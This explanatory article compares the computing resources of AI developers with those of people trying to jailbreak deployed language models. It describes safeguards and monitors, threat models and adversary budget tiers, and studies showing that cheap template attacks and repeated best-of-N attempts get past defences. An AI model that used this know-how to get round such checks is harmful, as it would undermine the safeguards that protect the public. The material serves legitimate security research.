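# Compute asymmetry between AI developers and the adversaries of deployed language models

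## What does an attack on a deployed model require?

Compute asymmetry is the gap in computing power between the companies that build language models and the people who try to misuse them. A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. The developers of the most capable models forbid certain uses, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and they own or rent far more hardware than almost anyone seeking that help could afford. Despite this advantage, FAR.AI (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its testers had reliably bypassed the safeguards of two leading models for less than $300 each, while two others withstood the attacks.

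An adversary is any person or group, from a bored teenager to an intelligence service, trying to get a model to help with something its developer forbids. What an adversary needs depends first on how the developer makes the model available.

### How developers serve and guard a model

People can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it behaves, stay on the developer's servers. A user sends text to a data centre, where the model generates a reply in small pieces of text called tokens. Business customers usually pay by the token. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An adversary attacking a closed model has no direct access to it, and every attempt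 passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer has no such control over attacks on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

There may be several ways to access the same closed model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Because one model can have several access routes, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major route rather than once per model.

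Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The oldest is refusal training, in which human or AI raters score the model's answers during training and the scores are used to steer it towards declining harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls this the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers of leading models therefore now routinely add classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block any that look dangerous. When the classifiers around Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and accepts that they catch some harmless requests. In Anthropic's early data, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

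Other checks examine how the model produces its answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's results, recommends this because the reasoning may reveal that the model is about to comply before the answer does. Monitors called probes instead read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Probes are attractive partly because monitors that read text add delay and computation. The report adds that probes can be harder to evade than text filters, since they draw on the model's own processing of what it is writing.

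Account monitoring works on a longer timescale, because a request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious alongside the same customer's earlier requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. A developer that recognises such a pattern can close the account.

Engineers call this stacking of measures defence-in-depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in the next. Suppose refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten and a classifier misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, one request in a hundred gets past both. But an attack is in effect a search for requests on which both layers fail, so an adversary's success rate will be higher than one in a hundred.

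Another advantage of a closed model is that its developer can repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a weakness once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Within weeks of launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to the model and restored it with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks the attack technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases".

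### Jailbreaks and threat models

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, formally defines the model as a function *M* that turns prompts into responses. The adversary takes a harmful prompt *P* that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T* to it, and gets the response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge uses the original prompt because the transformed one may no longer show what the adversary wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful prompts for which the jailbreak succeeds.

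Some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful answers. Anthropic noted in 2026 that the field had no agreed scale for this difference. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests models with most of the leading developers, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

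A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what resources and access they have, and it shows why consistency matters. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic considered people who use a model's guidance to develop and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expected them to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. If such a person asked thirty questions, a trick that works one time in ten would get answers to about three of them, while a universal jailbreak at FAR.AI's threshold would get answers to twenty-two or more.

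A threat model also specifies what access the adversary has. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box adversaries, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box adversaries, who have its parameters. Someone attacking a closed model normally has only black-box access. Their survey also assumes that the adversary cannot retrain the model, which excludes fine-tuning attacks, where further training removes the safeguards. This assumption is reasonable for prompts sent to a closed service but not for a model that people have downloaded, so a robustness result means little unless the reader knows which threat model was used.

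### What an adversary spends

Compute is the easiest of an adversary's resources to count. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the standard approximation that running text through a model takes 2*NL* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 4 trillion operations (2 × 8 billion × 250) to write a 250-token reply. The researchers prefer this count to hours or dollars because it does not change with the chip or the software. It can later be converted into energy, time or money.

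On a closed model, though, the developer's hardware generates the answers, and the adversary pays to query it. At Fable 5's launch prices, an attempt with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out costs six cents, and a thousand such attempts cost $60. The adversary's own compute goes to supporting tasks, such as running a second model to draft the attempts or grade the replies.

Skill can matter more than either. FAR.AI's testers built two sets of attacks from the same stock of parts. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks models with permission, or for research, to find their weaknesses) picked 500 by hand. The expert's set contained roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models, but neither set contained any for the two stronger ones. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert did best where random search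 did best, so expertise seems to have helped more with exploiting weaknesses that random search also found than with finding new ones.

The remaining requirements are time and accounts. An adversary who needs weeks of help needs a jailbreak that keeps working for weeks, and the developer may patch it at any time. They must also keep an account open, or replace it each time the developer closes it, and every failed attempt adds to the record that might expose them.

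More compute can substitute for some of these requirements. An adversary who doesn't know which combinations are promising can try thousands of them, though this is wasteful, and can save time by running attempts in parallel. The adversary can also reduce the number of queries the developer sees by testing attacks on a downloaded model and sending only the best to the real target, though an attack that works on one model often fails on another. However, compute does not provide a closed model's parameters, and some of the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues compared need those parameters to run directly against a model. Compute also does not provide accounts, and an adversary with a very large cluster of chips must still send its attempts through the same monitored interface as other users.

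### Two opposite asymmetries

The developer has far more compute in total but must defend every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. A check that takes little compute on one request takes a great deal when run on all traffic. Xu and colleagues point out that many defences run a model several times, or call a second one, to guard against a single query that might be harmful. A successful defence is also hard to demonstrate. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, the developer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

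An adversary has little compute but may need to find only one attack that works. Xu and colleagues say this is part of why research on defences lags behind research on attacks. Once an adversary finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it with almost no further effort, and an adversary stopped by one developer can try another developer's model.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a safe system should refuse by default and list the conditions for access. A mistake in that list shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what to refuse lets someone in, possibly without anyone noticing. A general-purpose assistant almost has to allow by default, since nobody can list in advance everything that people may usefully ask. Fable 5 moved partway towards refusing by default in biology and chemistry. At launch, most requests in those fields went to the weaker model,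 and Anthropic planned to give selected researchers access through a vetting programme. Honest biologists outside the programme were left with the weaker model for most requests in their field.

The adversary's advantage also shrinks as they need more answers. One success is enough to get a single piece of information, but someone who needs dozens of answers over two months has to escape notice every time, while the developer needs to detect them only once. Anthropic relies on this. It thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the same idea, called compromise recording, using the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief can't rob without leaving visible damage. They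 had doubts about using it for computers, because a clever intruder could erase the traces. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model has no obvious way to erase the developer's logs, though they keep any answers they got before being detected.

### Work factor

Both asymmetries are about effort, which classical security measures with the work factor. The work factor of a protection is the effort needed to get around it, and it is compared with the resources of a likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone who must type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million per second would exhaust them in less than half a second.

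Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models in the same way. They imagine giving two models the same harmful request. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort to break. They think developers should aim to make attacks take enough effort to deter realistic adversaries, and should not expect perfect robustness.

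One can calculate the work factor of a password because the obvious attack is to try every possibility, and the number of possibilities is known. But Saltzer and Schroeder saw that many protections fail only when somebody finds a mistake in them, and nobody can say reliably how long that search will take. Jailbreaking is a search of this kind. If a tester breaks a model for $300, an adversary with the same tools and some luck needs about $300 or less. A tester who spends $14,000 and finds nothing may still have missed a cheaper method, as FAR.AI acknowledges about its own figures.

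The password example also shows that a work factor is high or low only relative to a particular attacker. Anthropic's 2025 report focused on individuals seeking weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, the company also expected determined attempts from people who could profit from cyberattacks, and it had become worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous biology. Stronger safeguards use more compute and turn away more honest users, so a developer has to choose a defence target, meaning the adversary, with a stated budget and skill, that its safeguards must withstand. That adversary could be a hobbyist with a free evening, a criminal group that expects a return on its money, or a state with its own data centres.

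## How much compute does each side have?

Hobbyists, criminal groups, states and AI companies use very different hardware, so a comparison needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 for training and running AI models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, whose researchers track AI hardware, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

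### Developers

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's researchers therefore work backwards from electrical power, spending and what they know of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
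| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top two is uncertain, but all five developers had between half a million and two and a half million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's figure is among the better founded because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt.

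These figures are now a year old and almost certainly too low. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI hardware from cloud companies. Five such companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A great deal of compute is therefore available to rent, including by adversaries.

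Anthropic disclosed its plans for future compute as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. It had committed to about $895.4 billion in spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, according to a securities filing of 2 November reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). These are scheduled payments, so the total is a poor measure of the hardware Anthropic has today. Of the total, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Payments on the rest continue until 2045. For comparison, Anthropic's operating expenses were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and more than half of that was for computing and infrastructure.

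### States

Governments say little about the computers their intelligence agencies use, so outsiders have to start from national totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

China's share is small partly because US export controls restrict what it can buy. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using at the time. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is also very uncertain. Domestic production is unlikely to close the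 gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power capacity of its buildings from the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. In a broad search of other Chinese sites, they found just two that were likely to match or slightly exceed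 Horinger.

None of these figures measures how much compute a government could use in an attack. Horinger belongs to a company and probably serves many kinds of customer. A government might requisition such a site in an emergency, but that would take capacity away from its own AI industry. National totals are best read as an upper limit, which is low for most countries outside the United States and China.

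### RAND's five tiers of adversary

Criminal groups and hobbyists don't publish accounts or build facilities that show up in satellite images, so it is easier to size them by budget. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) on preventing theft of advanced models' parameters. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and defined five tiers of "operational capacity" for cyber operations, each with a rough upper limit on people, time and money.

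The two lowest tiers are each equivalent to the work of one person. In an amateur attempt (tier 1), the person has broad security skills, several days, up to $1,000 and no infrastructure prepared in advance. In a professional opportunistic effort (tier 2), the person has several weeks, up to $10,000 and their own attack tools and servers.

Tier 3 covers well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. It corresponds to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million.

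States dominate the top two tiers. A standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution (tier 4) is equivalent to 100 people from several professions, including hacking and espionage, working for a year with up to $10 million. A top-priority operation (tier 5) is equivalent to 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for several years with up to $1 billion. Operations in both tiers can also use state resources that no criminal group has, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

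The tiers classify operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency capable of a tier 5 operation will run most of its operations with far fewer resources, and only a handful of targets in the world will face a tier 5 operation. RAND also describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so an adversary with $100,000 falls between two of them. A June 2024 revision of the report changed only the acknowledgments, the formatting and an appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models, still uses five tiers.

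RAND designed the scale for theft, which, unlike jailbreaking, requires getting inside a company's network. The scale's budgets apply to jailbreaking better than its skills do, since a talented spy may not be especially good at writing prompts.

### From dollars to FLOP

To convert a budget into computing work, divide it by the hourly price of a chip and multiply by the work the chip does in an hour:

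FLOP = (budget ÷ price per hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves in practice. The calculation below assumes 40%, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) implies a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each H100-equivalent. An H100 performs about half as many operations at the 16-bit precision common in training, or 10¹⁵ per second. One H100-hour therefore yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

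The assumed price of $2 per H100-hour is close to what OpenAI's spending implies. If $50 billion is triple its 2025 compute budget, OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025. Its fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during that year. An average of about a million, running all year, provides roughly 9 billion H100-hours at a little under $2 each. Smaller customers pay more. Even Anthropic says in its filing that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. Assuming $2 therefore overstates how much compute adversaries can buy.

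At these rates, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The table shows how much compute each tier could buy if it spent its whole budget renting chips. It compares that amount with the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which outside analysts estimate at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows how long Anthropic's December 2025 fleet would take to supply the same number of H100-hours.

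| Tier | Budget | H100-hours | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4's training | Time on Anthropic's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 500 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 | $10,000 | 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | 15 seconds |
| 3 | $1 million | 500,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 4% | 25 minutes |
| 4 | $10 million | 5 million | 7 × 10²⁴ | 36% | 4 hours |
| 5 | $1 billion | 500 million | 7 × 10²⁶ | 36 times | 17.5 days |

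Two published costs suggest that the conversion is about right, if a little optimistic. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) equates 10²³ FLOP of training with "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more", and the formula gives about $140,000. For GPT-4, the formula gives $28 million, while RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips that cost more per operation, which explains at least some of the gap. Doubling the price and halving the utilisation would divide every FLOP figure by four, but the tiers span a factor of a million, so this matters little.

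GPT-4 is an old model, and the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest ones. A hypothetical stand-in is a training run that uses a tenth of Anthropic's December 2025 fleet for 100 days. It would take about 290 million H100-hours, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and cost about $570 million at the same price. A tier 5 operation could afford one such run but not quite two. A tier 4 operation could afford less than 2% of one, and a criminal group in tier 3 could afford less than 0.2%.

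### Where the comparison misleads

No real operation would spend its whole budget on chips. Tier 4 has 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, or at most $100,000 per person. If salaries come out of the budget, hardly anything is left for hardware. A criminal group of ten that works for six months on $1 million has $200,000 per person-year, which leaves more for hardware, but it also has to pay for accounts, servers and ways of hiding its identity. Some adversaries steal compute or model access, which doesn't show up in any budget.

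A state, however, may have hardware that is not counted in an operation's budget. The Horinger site could supply the 500 million H100-hours in the bottom row of the table in about eight and a half months. Building it cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than six times the tier 5 limit, but an agency borrowing it would not pay that. For the few states with large data centres, compute is limited more by competing uses than by the budget of any one operation.

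The comparison with a training run also makes small budgets look less useful than they are. An adversary doesn't need to train a model comparable to the deployed one, and can use a much smaller model to draft attempts and grade replies. A short reply from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion FLOP, so the $1,000 budget of a tier 1 attempt would pay for about 180 million replies. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even a tenth of that number is more than any person could read.

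An adversary would run out of money for queries long before that. At six cents per attempt on Fable 5, $1,000 buys about 17,000 attempts and $1 million buys about 17 million. Owning chips does not reduce that bill. It would also be hard to disguise 17 million attempts as ordinary use.

A FLOP also achieves more over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, as researchers found better training methods. If that trend has continued since GPT-4's release in March 2023, matching GPT-4 would now take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A tier 3 group could rent that for under $600,000, so a budget that covers a negligible share of today's most advanced training run may still be enough to train a model that was among the best a few years ago. The group would also need the data and the expertise,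 and developers keep many of the best methods secret. Anyone who just wants a model of that standard can download one for free.

The main problem for developers is that they already use almost all of their compute for other work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, which includes training. Neither share measures how much it used for safeguards. If Anthropic had devoted 1% of its December 2025 fleet to defence, it would have had about 100 million H100-hours a year for that purpose. This is twenty times what a tier 4 operation could rent with its entire budget, but only a fifth of what a tier 5 operation could rent over several years. A developer that devotes very little of its compute to defence can therefore use more than every criminal group and most state operations. Against a state's highest priorities, its advantage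 depends on how much of the fleet it is willing to divert from customers and research.

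## How far does more compute help an attacker?

Whether an adversary's budget is large enough depends on how much compute the attack uses. Published attack success rates usually omit this figure, as if every attempt took the same effort.

### Counting the FLOP in an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up all the computing that goes into an attack, an approach they call compute-aware evaluation. A forward pass, which runs text through a model, takes the 2*NL* FLOP introduced earlier. Some attacks also use backward passes, which calculate how small changes to the prompt would affect the answer and require about twice as much compute. One step of an attack may include passes through the target, a second model that rewrites the prompt, and a judge model.

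For each harmful request, the attack continues until it succeeds or has used ten steps. The researchers plot the share of requests broken so far against the average FLOP used per request, which gives a risk-compute curve. The curve reaches 50% at the compute needed to break half of the requests. If an attack never reaches 50%, they record this compute as infinite, although this only means that ten steps were not enough.

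The researchers tested ten models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters against three families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the target's own parameters to search for better prompts. Model-rewritten prompts come from a second model that revises the request after each refusal. Templates are ready-made wrappers placed around a request. The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100), and the researchers repeated each run with ten random seeds. The table gives the compute needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests, in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOP), for nine of the models. They used the tenth only to test whether attacks carry over between models.

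| Model | Gradient-based | Model-rewritten | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after example conversations | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
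| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The gradient-based attack uses so much compute because it tries 128 candidate prompts at every step. With the backward pass and overheads, one step takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of about 100 tokens, that is 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or roughly 180 TFLOP, so 400 TFLOP is enough for about two steps. Despite the extra compute, the attack succeeded within ten steps on only 73% of the requests put to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 97% for rewritten prompts and 94% for templates.

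### One second on one chip

At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 400 TFLOP (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) each second. The most compute-intensive of the three attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 therefore takes about one second on one chip. At $2 per hour, that costs about a twentieth of a cent, so the $1,000 available to an amateur in RAND's lowest tier would pay for 1.8 million such attacks.

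Real attacks run more slowly than this. Ehghaghi and colleagues used an Nvidia L40S, a less powerful chip than the H100, and each gradient-based run through 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours, or up to three minutes per request. Three minutes still costs only ten cents at the H100's price, so a lack of compute rarely stops an attack on a small model.

The compute required would not protect a larger model either. If a model had a trillion parameters, all used for every token, and the attack succeeded after the same number of steps, it would take about two and a half minutes of H100 time. Getting the parameters would be harder for the adversary than getting the compute.

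There are other reasons to doubt that these figures apply to a defended frontier system. The models in the study had no classifiers around them, and the attacker had no account that a developer could close. An attack also counted as a success if it got one answer to one request, and some requests were mild, such as how to download pirated files without getting caught. For that request, the second model gradually softened the wording until it was asking how to share open-source software. The judge saw only the softened version and still marked the harmless reply as unsafe. Errors like this make models look easier to break than they are. On the other hand, none of the three attacks was tailored to the target's defences, and a determined adversary would probably tailor theirs.

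### What training and size do to the cost

A model can become less safe as its developer continues to train it. Tulu 3 is a good example because a version is available from each stage of training. The first stage after basic training, in which the model imitates example conversations, raised the compute needed for a template attack from 9 to 52 TFLOP. Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers then lowered it to 41 TFLOP, and a final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered it to 26. Within ten steps, templates succeeded on 50% of the requests after the first of these stages and 90% after the last.

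Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewarding checkable answers gave the model less reason to refuse. If so, a developer that tests a model's safeguards and then trains it further for other skills may release a model with weaker safeguards than the version it tested.

Training aimed directly at safety had mixed effects too. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 took more compute to break with rewritten prompts and slightly more with templates, but the gradient-based attack became much more effective. The researchers attribute this to the model having been trained on attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based attacks produce strings that no person would write. Protection also varied by subject. With templates, breaking half of the harassment requests took about five times as much compute as breaking half of the cybercrime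 requests.

Larger models take more compute to attack, partly because they take more compute to run. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, which makes each pass through it take about 15 times as much compute. The compute for the template attack rose less than threefold, probably because much of it goes to running the judge, which stayed the same size. An adversary who read the replies instead of running a judge would need even less compute.

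### Does a costlier attack mean a safer model?

An earlier study that also counted FLOP, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a model is not always safer when an attack on it needs more compute. The study proposed a threat model that limits the adversary by counting the total FLOP spent on creating a jailbreak and by putting a filter in front of the target that rejects prompts too unlike natural text.

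One study compared two kinds of filter on Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests and the study's strongest attack. One filter looks up how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. The other uses the language model itself to measure how surprising the text is, which forces the adversary to run the model far more often. The table below shows the results after the attack was adapted to each filter. The last column converts FLOP into dollars at the rates used above.

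| Filter | Attack success rate | Median FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 cents |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 cents |
| The model's own judgement | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 33 cents |

The attack worked equally often against both filters, but the second made it more than four times as expensive. Boreiko and colleagues think such a filter creates a false sense of security, because a tester with a fixed budget may give up and conclude that the model is robust. The dollar figures support this view, since raising the cost from 7 cents to 33 cents would not deter an attacker, even though it looks like a large improvement on a logarithmic chart.

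### Repeated attempts

The simplest way for an attacker to use more compute is to repeat the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and five hundred give more than 99%.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so success across a whole set rises more slowly. The easy ones fall early and the hard ones remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after many attempts is then approximately

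unbroken share = *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on the attack, the target, the judge and the set of requests. A low α means that many requests are extremely hard. Suppose α is 0.4 and a hundred attempts leave half of the requests unbroken. A thousand attempts would then leave about 20%, and ten thousand would leave about 8%. Each tenfold increase in spending removes 60% of what remains.

A tester can estimate the effect of a large attack from a small one. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack on the first attempt may not be the best after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

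*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the formula. In tests of up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open-weight models, α rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, so hard requests were broken faster than a fixed α would predict. Starting from 100 attempts, Biroli's own formula predicted the share of requests still unbroken after more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models, while the formula from Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Most of these experiments added random noise inside the model, which attackers cannot do to a closed model, but a smaller test that altered characters in the prompt followed the same pattern.

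Biroli's check on the judges matters more for what an adversary gets. On one model, an automated judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, but a person who read a sample found that only 14% of the flagged replies were harmful, or about one in 160 of all replies. A stricter judge flagged 0.3% of replies and was right about 79% of those. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never yielded a harmful answer. A very long search also gives a lenient judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, so success rates near 100% after many attempts deserve suspicion.

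More attempts help only if they differ from one another. Sending the same prompt again gains nothing if the model always gives the same reply, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many distinct replies each request produced. A successful prompt may also be hard to reuse. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), successful text prompts produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again. Such a prompt is far from a universal jailbreak, and the attacker has to search again for each new question.

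Suppose an adversary has thirty questions and needs about a thousand attempts for each, or 30,000 requests in all. At six cents per request, the price of a short exchange with Fable 5 at its launch, they would cost $1,800. A professional in RAND's second tier could afford that, but would also have to avoid losing the account while the model refused, or the classifiers stopped, nearly all of the requests.

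### Counting calls instead of FLOP

Outsiders can't count FLOP for closed models, because the 2*NL* formula needs the number of parameters, which developers rarely publish. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts target calls and compares attacks at the same number of calls. Every reply from the target counts as one call, including refusals and blocked replies.

Rate limits and account bans often make calls to the developer's model scarcer than compute for an attacker. Measuring an attack only by its total FLOP hides this. Two attacks may use the same total, yet one may run on the adversary's own hardware while the other sends hundreds of suspicious requests to the developer.

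He et al. re-tested eleven attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls per request. The ranking of the attacks again depended on the number of calls allowed. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one attack in which a second model drafts the prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation led by 96% to 91.5%. Complicated methods often did no better than simple ones. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 91% of requests across the five models, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that used a second model to write prompts.

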